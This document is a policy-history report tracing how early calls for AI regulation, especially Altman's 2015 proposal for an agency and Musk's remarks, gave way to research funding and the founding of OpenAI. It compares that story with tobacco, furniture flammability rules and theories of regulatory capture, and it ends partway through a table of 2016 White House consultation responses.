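# When industry calls for regulation become calls for research funding: AI, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, acid rain and climate

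## What it means for a call for regulation to become a call for research

The people who build a risky technology sometimes ask governments to regulate it. Governments can respond in many ways, from creating an agency with the power to forbid the work to funding research on it. In artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and pollution control, research funding has often come first, and sometimes it has been the only response. Research can produce knowledge about a hazard, but it can't make a company stop as a regulator can, so somebody still has to act on the findings.

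AI offers a small example. In March 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, called in *Machine intelligence, part 2* for governments to regulate superhuman AI and for the United States to create a new agency to do so. That December OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit research company, with Altman as co-chair and $1 billion in commitments from its backers. The dates alone don't establish that the proposed regulator turned into a laboratory.

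In this report, an "ask" is whatever a company, scientist or group requests of government in a dated document. An ask softens when the same party later requests something weaker, or when government weakens the original request.

### The strength of an ask

Asks fall on a scale of five steps, with research money at the bottom and prior approval at the top.

| Strength | What the party requests | A plain example |
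|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prior approval or licensing | A company may not sell a new medicine until a drug agency approves it |
| 4 | Binding standards with penalties | Sofa makers must use filling that resists a small flame, or pay a fine |
| 3 | Mandatory disclosure | Food companies must print the sugar content on the packet |
| 2 | Voluntary testing or reporting | Car makers may send models to a public crash-test centre, with no penalty for staying away |
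| 1 | Research funding | The government pays universities to find out how a chemical affects the liver |

Steps 3 to 5 are binding rules, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce against a private party, while steps 1 and 2 bind nobody. The numbers therefore rank the requests but don't measure the distance between them. A company that retreats from step 4 to step 3 is still calling for a binding rule, but it no longer is if it retreats to step 2.

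Altman's post called for regulatory oversight, mandatory safeguards and research funding, so a reader could make it look strong or weak by choosing which item to quote. The score should reflect the strongest request in a document, with the others noted beside it. Scope also matters, but the scale doesn't measure it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for governing superintelligence would have exempted models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits, and the blog Jabberwocking objected that only far-off systems would then face any rules. A request for licensing can therefore score 5 even if the company making it would face no new burden that year.

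### What counts as research

Risk research is research into a technology's hazards and how to prevent them. Development research aims to make the technology more capable, cheaper or more widely used. Ministers and reporters tend to call both "research", which makes headline figures hard to read. Suppose a government announces a billion dollars for AI research and divides it like this:

| Invented budget line | $ million |
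|---|---|
| Computing centres | 450 |
| Applications in medicine, farming and defence | 250 |
| Better learning algorithms | 180 |
| Scholarships | 70 |
| "Trustworthy AI" | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Only the last line sounds like risk research, and $30 million of it goes to making models more accurate for customers. That leaves $20 million, or 2 per cent of the total, for studying how the technology might do harm. If the legislature doubles every line, the announcement grows by $1 billion and the risk research by $20 million. An official could in good faith count the whole last line, or 5 per cent, because a more accurate model also makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Some work does serve both purposes, and anyone who reports a percentage should say whether it includes that work.

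Research can also accompany a rule or take its place. Altman's post offered funding to groups "that comply with all of this", so the research money came with the regulation and rewarded compliance. The American tobacco industry is a clear case of research taking the place of a rule. In 1954 the heads of the biggest companies, with the public relations executive John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, and the plan was to amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. The companies paid for this research themselves, so it was not an ask in the sense above.

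Most cases are less blatant, and outsiders can rarely see the motive, but they can check whether the programme's terms tie the research to a regulatory decision. A statute might, for example, fund five years of study and then require an agency to decide whether to regulate. If it funds only the study, any later rule will need a new political fight.

### Evidence that an ask softened

The most accessible evidence of such a change is a pair of dated texts that differ. The comparison works much better when both documents have the same purpose, as with two drafts of one bill or two submissions by one company to the same committee. Altman's statements from 2015 are a weaker pair. In June, three months after his post, he told a conference that in Barack Obama's place he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research, and the reported remark did not mention an agency. Galef (2015), in *Sam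 Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, put that sum at about ten thousand times the size of the grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The remark does not show that Altman had given up on regulation, because it was one answer on a stage and the March post had already asked for research money.

Even a good pair of texts does not show who made the change. Establishing that requires a record of the editing, such as minutes, marked-up drafts, or a lobbyist's letter whose wording appears in the final law. Such records are scarce. Historians know the tobacco companies' intentions unusually well because litigation forced the companies to release their internal files.

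Sometimes the exchange of regulation for research funding is visible. If a committee struck the licensing section from a bill and doubled the bill's research grants in the same sitting, that would be stronger evidence of an exchange than if the two events were a year apart. Even then, the committee might have lacked the votes for licensing and doubled the grants for unrelated reasons.

Finally, a participant may have stated the reason. A private statement usually deserves more weight than a public one, because the writer had no audience to please. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large tobacco company based in Britain, which shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements did not work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to avoid effective mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments. On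 the scale above, they deliberately offered step 2 to prevent step 3 or 4.

Without evidence of these kinds, we know only that a firm asked for a regulator and the government later funded research. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2013) complained that generations of scholars had found policy matching industry's wishes and concluded that it was regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Few of them could rule out other explanations, such as that industry and the public wanted the same thing. Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore made causation part of their definition, which requires that the diversion from the public interest come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in Wallach, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*).

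In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers took this as a textbook case of capture, with established stations shutting out competitors. Wallach's review describes how Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that radio engineers had worried about interference, manufacturers had feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs had objected to losing frequencies. The broadcasters themselves were split, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. The capture story fit the outcome well but was largely wrong. Likewise, a legislature that funds research after a company asks for licensing may have listened to scientists, disliked new agencies, or found it easier to enlarge an existing budget than to write a new law.

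In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US federal AI rules and requests for information. They looked for "information capture", in which well-resourced firms gain influence by overwhelming regulators with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against one version of the claim that industry captures regulators, but the study doesn't cover private meetings or the research that companies pay for before anyone cites it.

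### Why a firm might ask for rules, and then prefer research

The simplest motive for calling for regulation is that the people in charge are worried. Altman wrote that technology is often over-regulated but that AI should be an exception because human survival was at stake. Outsiders cannot verify that the worry is sincere, but they have no good reason to rule that out from the start.

Public trust is another motive, and it is better documented. In the early 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported a bill to put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company had a poor reputation and stood to benefit from being associated with a regulator. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that in the company's market research, 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes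 can be safe.

A firm may also want one rule in place of many. In 1975 California began to require that the foam in upholstered furniture withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* recounts that many manufacturers then built everything they sold in the United States to the Californian test, because separate product lines were not worth the trouble. A company that expects the strictest large state's rules to determine its costs has reason to ask for a national law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. Its wish for preemption does not show how strict it wants the national law to be.

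Safety rules can also hurt a large firm's smaller rivals, because the rules often carry fixed costs, which a large firm spreads over more sales. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Big companies can afford to prove new drugs safe more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the business after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Wallach suspects that Philip Morris wanted FDA regulation to make life hard for upstarts, so the same lobbying campaign can be read in two quite different ways. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades.

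The general theory behind the suspicion dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, described the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to use. As a rule, Stigler wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the licensing of American road haulage, where the number of licensed carriers fell while more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year. Stigler also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Across 48 states, the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (and so less exposed to competition from trucks), and where the roads were better.

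Stigler argued that an industry with political power will usually seek control over who may enter it, rather than money. His example was the import quotas that American oil companies wanted, which cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices. The industry would have done equally well with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners would have entered to claim a share. Stigler saw the same problem in federal research funding, where even the leading universities had found no way to keep other claimants out.

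By Stigler's theory, a firm that asks for licensing and gets a research programme appears to have lost. It has given up a barrier against competitors for grants that those competitors can also win. Perhaps it lacked the power to get a licence on good terms, or never expected licensing to favour it, or perhaps somebody else wanted the research. Stigler allowed an exception for industries where new money barely increases supply, because existing firms keep it. But his theory explains the original request for regulation much better than its softening into a call for research. Carpenter and Moss's idea of "corrosive capture", in which industry pressure leaves the public with less regulation than would serve it, fits the softening more closely. Wallach notes that the older theorists would not have counted a failure to act as capture.

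A firm can have several reasons to prefer research once a rule becomes concrete. Taxpayers fund the work, nobody has to change a product while it goes on, and the firm may receive some of the grants. The firm can also influence what regulators later measure. In 1999, while the tobacco industry was fighting the FDA's authority in court, an internal Philip Morris presentation advised that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" to answer any significant scientific questions that remained, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. Or the firm may believe, as many people with no commercial interest do, that nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule.

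### The case for research first

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the problem in 1980, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Someone who takes the first half of this dilemma seriously has a strong argument for funding research before writing rules.

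A rule has to require something, and a regulator has to be able to check it. Altman admitted in his post that nobody knew how to build some of the safeguards he wanted to make compulsory. If a government had required them in 2015, the law would have amounted to a ban or, more likely, gone unenforced. Legislators who act before they understand a technology also have to rely on someone else's understanding, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws may give companies control of the regulator because they hold the expertise. Publicly funded risk research is one way for a government to acquire its own expertise.

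Worse, a bad rule can do harm and still remain in force. California's furniture flammability test is the standard example. Manufacturers passed it by adding flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. By 2003 it was clear that the most common of these persisted in the environment and built up in living things, and Americans carried as much as ten times the European level in their bodies. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* cites levels in Californian house dust 7 to 10 times those elsewhere in the United States and Canada. Researchers came to doubt whether the chemicals, in the amounts used, did much to stop furniture burning, according to *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*. California banned the main mixture, but the test was still in force, so manufacturers switched to other retardants. The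 state's revised test, which foam could pass without such chemicals, took effect in January 2014, almost 39 years after the original.

One defender of the old test, a former official of the bureau that ran it, pointed out in *Lost in the Mail* (Fox and Hounds Daily, 2014) that furniture fires had fallen by 84 per cent nationally since 1975, and deaths from them by 67 per cent. The official also credited the decline in smoking and the spread of smoke alarms, so it is hard to tell how much the test contributed. Even so, a few years' research on how sofas burn and where the chemicals go would have cost little compared with what followed.

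Waiting, though, worsens the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people acquire an interest in a technology's continuing and then resist control. Regulators have often caught up anyway, as they did with car exhausts after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but mainly where the hazard worked through familiar physical processes. The same article draws on a study of fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure pushes officials to resolve uncertainty optimistically. If they are right, leaving a research question unanswered tends in practice to favour carrying on.

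Genus and Stirling stress Collingridge's advice to keep options open and to prefer decisions that people can correct later. He did not conclude that governments should wait, and his advice would count against both a 39-year furniture test and an uncontrolled technology. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a contribution to a continuing dispute, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish limits on what developers may do from requirements on how they do it. They compare the first to banning a food ingredient and the second to requiring a nutrition label. Ignorance about an ingredient may be a fair reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay the label, which helps people find out what they are eating. On the five-step scale, the argument for research first is therefore strongest against a premature standard at step 4 and weakest against disclosure at step 3.

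## The first calls for an AI agency, 2014 to 2015

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called for AI regulation about four months before Altman did. When an audience member asked him about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium on 24 October 2014, Musk said it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that regulators should oversee the field, "maybe" both nationally and internationally, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He did not name an agency or describe a rule.

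The remark is hard to place on the five-step scale. Oversight normally involves a power to inspect, which suggests a binding rule and so step 3 or higher, but Musk was answering a question on a stage and hedged twice in one sentence. Three days later, the Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) made him sound firmer by reporting that he proposed oversight at both levels, without the "maybe". His own words are therefore a better baseline for judging whether he later softened.

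Musk had no AI company in 2014, but he had tried to buy one. In *Complaint*, his first lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk (2024) recounts that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind, convinced him of the dangers of AI in 2012. When Google moved to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried and failed to raise the money to buy it themselves. His fear of AI was therefore hard to separate from his fear of Google, and both shaped what he and Altman did in 2015.

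### A letter about research

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Musk signed. It recommends "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want them to do. It lists law and economics among the subjects that could contribute, but it does not mention regulation or an agency. Strictly speaking, the letter is not an ask in this report's sense, because it does not address any government. If a government had acted on it, it would have funded research (step 1).

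Most of the field's leading figures signed the letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by the first day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft's research director and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The letter asked for more research and put no duty on any company, so signing it placed no burden on their employers.

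Four days later Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme that the institute would run. Most of the money was for technical AI research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER 2015). Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them.

Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years, and it kept $4 million of Musk's money for later (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave $1,186,000 of the first round, so Musk's share was a little under $6 million.

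This was mostly risk research, as defined in the previous section. Three projects studied how an AI system could learn what people prefer by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American AI society, worked on systems that detect situations they can't handle. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

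The same item gives the largest sum reported, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's work as both policy and technical research. So roughly a fifth of the first round went to a centre that might advise a regulator. The other 36 teams averaged about $150,000. The programme did not tie the work to a regulatory decision, and could not have done so because the money was private.

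Musk probably didn't soften his position in the eleven weeks between his MIT remark, at step 3 or higher, and the research letter, at step 1. Other people organised the letter, he gave money rather than asking for it, and within months he was helping to prepare another letter, this one in favour of regulation.

### Altman's five points

Altman published his post in two parts, and *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints both. In the first, dated 25 February 2015, he argued that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought a system that was indifferent to people and wiped them out while pursuing some other goal was more likely than a hostile one. The second part, from early March, is about what governments should do.

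Altman requested an agency in a single line. He wrote that the US government had lost the technology industry's trust over the previous couple of years, presumably with the surveillance disclosures of 2013 in mind, and so "We'd need a new agency to do this." He did not say how large the agency should be or what it could do to a company that disobeyed. He then listed five numbered points.

| Point | What Altman proposed | Step |
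|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government looks for groups that are building or using very powerful AI, and companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do | 3 |
| 2 | Compulsory safeguards during development, such as computers cut off from any network, human sign-off on each round of self-improvement, and outside review of code | 4 |
| 3 | The first superhuman system must not harm humanity, must watch for other such systems, and must otherwise have no effect on the world | 4 |
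| 4 | Plenty of research funding for groups that comply | 1 |
| 5 | A long-term framework for living alongside such systems | None |

Some of these scores are judgement calls. In point 1, Altman said only that showing regulators current capabilities "seems like a smart idea", but he put it under a heading of what regulation should do, so the natural reading is that disclosure would be mandatory. Companies would not have had to reveal how their systems worked. The other half of the point, that government should look for secret projects, is outside the scale because it would require nothing of companies.

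Point 2 is the strongest practical request. Altman named no penalties, but he expected the rules to work through funding, because venture capital firms and large companies avoid breaking major laws. The human sign-off could come from the company's own employee, and nothing in the post requires a developer to get the government's permission to start or continue. The post as a whole therefore scores 4, and the agency it proposed would not have issued licences. In 2023 Altman made a stronger request on this scale when he supported government licences for makers of the largest models, as the NZ Herald reported.

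Point 3 is worded as a binding standard, but nobody could have met it. Taken literally, it would limit the first superhuman system to detecting others. Altman wanted research on it to start at once, and he thought the safeguards in point 2, if possible at all, would also need "a huge amount of technical research and development". So he was calling for research in points 2, 3 and 4. A legislator who read the post in good faith could have concluded that research had to come first.

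Point 1 was the only rule in the post that was ready, because in 2015 companies could have shown an official what their systems did without any scientific advance. If the government had funded all the research in the post and put off everything else, it would have delayed that rule.

In point 4, Altman asked for funding for research and development in general, "especially for groups doing safety research". Compliant groups that were only building more capable AI would also have qualified.

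Altman thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, and he wanted rules that slowed innovation as little as possible. A company could have supported all five points in 2015 without expecting to change anything it was doing that year. He answered the objection that regulation would drive the work abroad by arguing that American companies were so far ahead in talent that a little regulation was unlikely to end their lead.

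In early 2015 the advocates of safety research and of regulation were to some extent the same people, and Altman treated the two as parts of one plan in his post. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, whose Open Philanthropy project helped to fund the institute's grants, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had signed the institute's letter. He gave particular thanks to Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, while Altman favoured an international forum.

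### The unpublished letter to the US government

In March 2015 Altman asked Musk to help write an open letter to the US government. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024), which Musk filed with former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis, dates the request to early March and describes the letter as stressing the need for regulation so that AI is created safely. Musk's first complaint dates the request to later that month, after the post. In both accounts, the two men began preparing the letter and asking influential people in technology whether they would sign it.

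These allegations come from Musk, who by 2024 owned a rival AI company. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose, so the verdict does not bear on whether the letter was real. Altman's June 2015 email, described below, confirms that it was.

Musk alleges that in April Hassabis, a leading AI developer, wrote to him that he had heard from several sources about the letter to the president calling for AI regulation. Musk replied that good regulation "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". Without the public comfort that oversight provides, he argued, an AI might cause great harm and the public might then want AI research banned. This is another, unusually direct statement of the public-trust motive.

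Five days after that exchange, by the same account, Hassabis announced the first meeting of an AI ethics board that Google had promised more than a year earlier, when it bought DeepMind. Musk was invited to join and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX. He says he decided afterwards that the board was "a façade to try to slow down any regulation of AI". If he was right, the episode resembles the tobacco companies' voluntary agreements. But he was accusing a competitor, and the timing is weak evidence for his claim, because Google had already promised the board and five days is very little time to set one up in response to a rumour.

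In the first complaint, Musk's lawyers also state that the letter came out on 28 October 2015 with over eleven thousand signatures, including those of Musk, Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This is almost certainly wrong. The details match the Future of Life Institute's research letter, whose web page shows the same date, 11,251 signatures and all three names, but that letter had been public since January. The institute's announcement of its grants, datelined 1 July, has the same October date on its website, so that is probably when the institute moved its pages.

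The lawyers seem to have confused two letters. The complaint describes a request for regulation, but a reader who looked up the letter would find a request for research and could mistake an apparent clerical error for evidence of softening. The amended complaint, which is verified and so made under oath, omits the claim of publication.

The account of Musk's meeting with President Obama changed in a similar way. According to the first complaint, Musk met Obama in 2015, explained the dangers of AI and argued for regulation. He felt that Obama understood, but no regulation followed. In the amended complaint, he only "reached out" to Obama to discuss his concerns. The meeting may well have happened, and if it did, Musk was still asking for binding rules in the year he paid for research. Neither complaint includes the exact date or the kind of regulation he wanted.

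### The laboratory comes first

On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to be built anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, ends with a promise to "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

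Altman's March post was about regulation, which he hoped would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". In the new message he proposed to organise the good guys himself. He still mentioned regulation, but only in the last line.

A month later Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The next three points covered staffing, governance and Musk's role. In the fifth, Altman thought it best "to wait for this to get going" and then release the letter himself, with a message that running the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory. Musk replied that evening, "Agree on all".

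This email exchange is the best evidence about what happened to the letter, because both men wrote privately and long before any lawsuit. Altman wrote that he could "just release it", so a text probably existed or was close to finished. He also expected more people to support it after its release, which suggests that signatures had come slowly. Altman put off the request and Musk agreed, but nothing in the email weakens it.

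Altman may have wanted to wait because the head of a working laboratory would carry more weight with officials than an investor with a blog, and his proposed covering message fits that explanation. A follower of Stigler would point out that he would also be asking for rules as the owner of a laboratory they governed, with a reason to prefer rules that suited it. He had no laboratory to protect in March. The email supports the first explanation slightly better but doesn't exclude the second, and Altman may have had both reasons.

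The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) catalogues exhibits from the first days of the trial. They include the June email that mentions a "regulation letter", but no draft of the letter, and none of them shows a request for an agency reworded as a request for funding. The letter may not have asked for an agency, since descriptions of it mention only regulation. A draft might appear in later exhibits or in the books about Altman and OpenAI by the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao. The emails show a postponement, followed by a privately funded laboratory.

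That summer Altman invited a group of men to a private dinner, and Musk came late (Hao 2025, *Book excerpt*). By the autumn the founders were discussing money and control. In an October email included in The Verge's list, Altman proposed that he and Musk form a "Safety Board" to act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws and the researchers' contracts, requiring the board's consent before the release of technology that might endanger humanity.

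This is formally prior approval, the highest step on the scale and more than Altman had asked of government in March. But the people who built the technology would also have approved it, and they could have changed the rule whenever they liked. It would have been a private promise with no public authority to enforce it. The certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, as quoted in Musk's first complaint, commits OpenAI to public benefit and to open-sourcing technology "when applicable", but the quoted clauses do not include the approval requirement.

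OpenAI announced itself three days later. The announcement contained no request to any government, and Altman's message about constraints did not accompany it. One reason may be that a petition to Washington would not have helped with recruiting. While they were drafting the announcement, Musk told Altman that its whole point was to attract talented people. There is no sign that Altman ever released the letter.

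In October Altman had been thinking of starting with $100 million. The backers eventually pledged $1 billion, but the money came in slowly. OpenAI's tax returns, which The Verge summarised, list revenue of about $13 million for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, though some early gifts went through another non-profit. Musk says he gave more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020.

Musk's research grants were for making AI safe, while the pledge was to OpenAI, whose first purpose, according to Altman's June email, was to build general AI before anyone else did. OpenAI set up a safety team, and its founders would have said that building AI carefully was a way to reduce the risk. Still, by the definitions in the previous section, most of its work was development research. This difference matters because the plan that displaced the regulation letter, at least for a time, added another developer to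 the field the letter was meant to regulate.

The founders had a theory of safety that did not depend on a regulator. They thought that if AI were widely shared, no single company could use it to dominate. Within a month of the launch, in January 2016, Hassabis told Musk by email that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and was "actually very dangerous". In response, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that open sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". The policy may have been sensible, but a handful of people had privately agreed to eventually reverse the main safeguard they had just offered the public, and nobody outside had a right to be consulted. An agency like the one in Altman's post would at least have had grounds to ask about the plan.

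Government came up again in July 2017. OpenAI had concluded early that year that it would need billions of dollars for computing, according to the timeline OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Chinese AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and its technology chief at the time, replied with three stages: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date.

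In the email, Brockman was listing forms that OpenAI itself might take, so a "government project" most likely meant that the state would fund or run the work. This would be public money for development research, much closer to the original Manhattan Project than to a grant for studying hazards. Brockman wasn't requesting it from anyone, and the phrase didn't refer to a regulator. But the email does show that, two years after the regulation letter, one of OpenAI's leaders could imagine the government sponsoring the laboratory.

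### The institute's letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute moved in the opposite direction, from calling only for research in its 2015 open letter to calling for regulation as well. In March 2023 it published a second well-known open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter also asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems, liability when AI causes harm, and public funding of technical safety research.

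The 2023 letter called for new authorities with powers over developers, which would put it at step 4 or higher. The moratorium is stricter than anything on the scale, because under licensing a company can apply for permission. Musk signed both letters. He had no AI company in 2015, but in 2023 he was founding xAI, which stood to gain if OpenAI paused. The institute had no AI product to sell, so its change of position is more informative than his.

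The pause letter had less support from industry than the 2015 call for research, which the three founders of DeepMind had signed. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed the pause letter by the time the NZ Herald reported on it, but few came from the leading AI laboratories. The institute continued without the companies, joining the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter on AI licensing in October 2023. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

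## US government plans for AI, 2016 to 2024: from agency proposals to research budgets

Altman's 2015 post described the proposed AI agency in a single line. At about the same time, two American lawyers set out in detail what such an agency might do. One proposed an agency that would not have regulated anyone, at least at first, and the other proposed one that would have changed who pays when an AI system hurts someone.

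### Two designs for an agency

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in *The case for a federal robotics commission* (Brookings, 2014). He opened with a dispute over Toyota cars that customers said had accelerated by themselves. The federal road-safety agency could not tell whether software was to blame, so it asked NASA engineers, who cleared the software in February 2011. Calo doubted that regulators could keep borrowing NASA's staff. Nevada had already made an avoidable mistake in its 2011 law on driverless cars, which defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking. The state had to repeal it and write a new definition.

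The commission would have started with a handful of engineers and lawyers. They would have advised legislators and other agencies, such as the transport department on driverless cars and the financial regulators on trading algorithms. They would also have brought industry and the public together and filed briefs in court cases about complex software, but they would not have written rules. Calo called a full enforcement body "deeply inadvisable" at that stage, because robotics outside factories and the military was still a young industry.

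The first task on his list was to channel federal money into basic robotics research, to solve the field's remaining technical problems. This is development research, so the proposal scores 1 on the five-step scale, although it has "commission" in its name and would have created a new federal body.

Calo granted that the White House science office or the national standards institute could do the commission's job for a while, but he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that might one day regulate in earnest. Libertarian critics disliked that prospect. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited bureaucratic precedents for doubting that the commission would remain advisory. Calo also mentioned that Google had lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, and he assumed it had wanted to remove uncertainty about whether its own cars were legal.

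In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Matthew Scherer (2016) took Musk's remark at MIT as a sign that the technology industry itself was worried. He proposed a stronger plan, in which Congress would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act and create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban any system. Companies could sell uncertified systems, but would face much harsher legal treatment if those systems did harm.

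Suppose a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian and causes $1 million of losses. If the agency had certified the robot, the pedestrian would have to prove that somebody had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. If it had not, the pedestrian could recover the whole $1 million without proving negligence, from any one company in the chain, including the shop that sold the robot. That company would then have to sue the others for their shares. Retailers would therefore have a strong reason to ask about certificates before stocking a robot.

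To get a certificate, a developer would have to test the system under the agency's rules and hand over the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would then run its own tests. Its rules might require developers to run their own tests on computers cut off from any network, as Altman had also proposed. Systems already on the market a year before the law would be presumed exempt. If every company behind a certified system was insolvent, victims could claim from a fund that the agency ran.

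Scherer's plan is closest to step 4 on the scale, though it doesn't fit exactly. Nobody would need permission to sell, so it isn't licensing, but staying out would bring a serious legal disadvantage, so it isn't a voluntary programme either. Courts, rather than inspectors, would do most of the enforcing.

Scherer's plan depends on people being able to sue after an AI system causes harm. He conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, liability might be useless and an approval system like the one for medicines might be necessary. He also suggested that the agency judge systems on "goal alignment", meaning whether they pursue the goals people want them to. Nobody in 2016 had a reliable test for that, so this agency too would have needed research before it could do all its work.

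Scherer also considered an alternative proposed by the law professor John McGinnis, a government body that would only subsidise safety research. He thought it might work better if developers who ignored the findings faced strong liability. This would have attached legal consequences to the funded research, which the federal programmes of the following years mostly did not do.

### The 2016 consultation

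The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on AI on 27 June 2016. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave its purpose as "recommending directions for research" and identifying challenges and opportunities. The questions covered law, governance, safety and control, so respondents could have called for a regulator. They had until 22 July to submit no more than 2,000 words.

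The White House (2016) published the 161 responses that September. One respondent recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and a truck driver warned that AI research would destroy his job. Companies, trade groups and consultants wrote at greater length, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces what they asked for.

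| Respondent | On rules | On research |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Caution; existing expert agencies take the lead; self-regulatory bodies | Federal support for long-term fundamental research |
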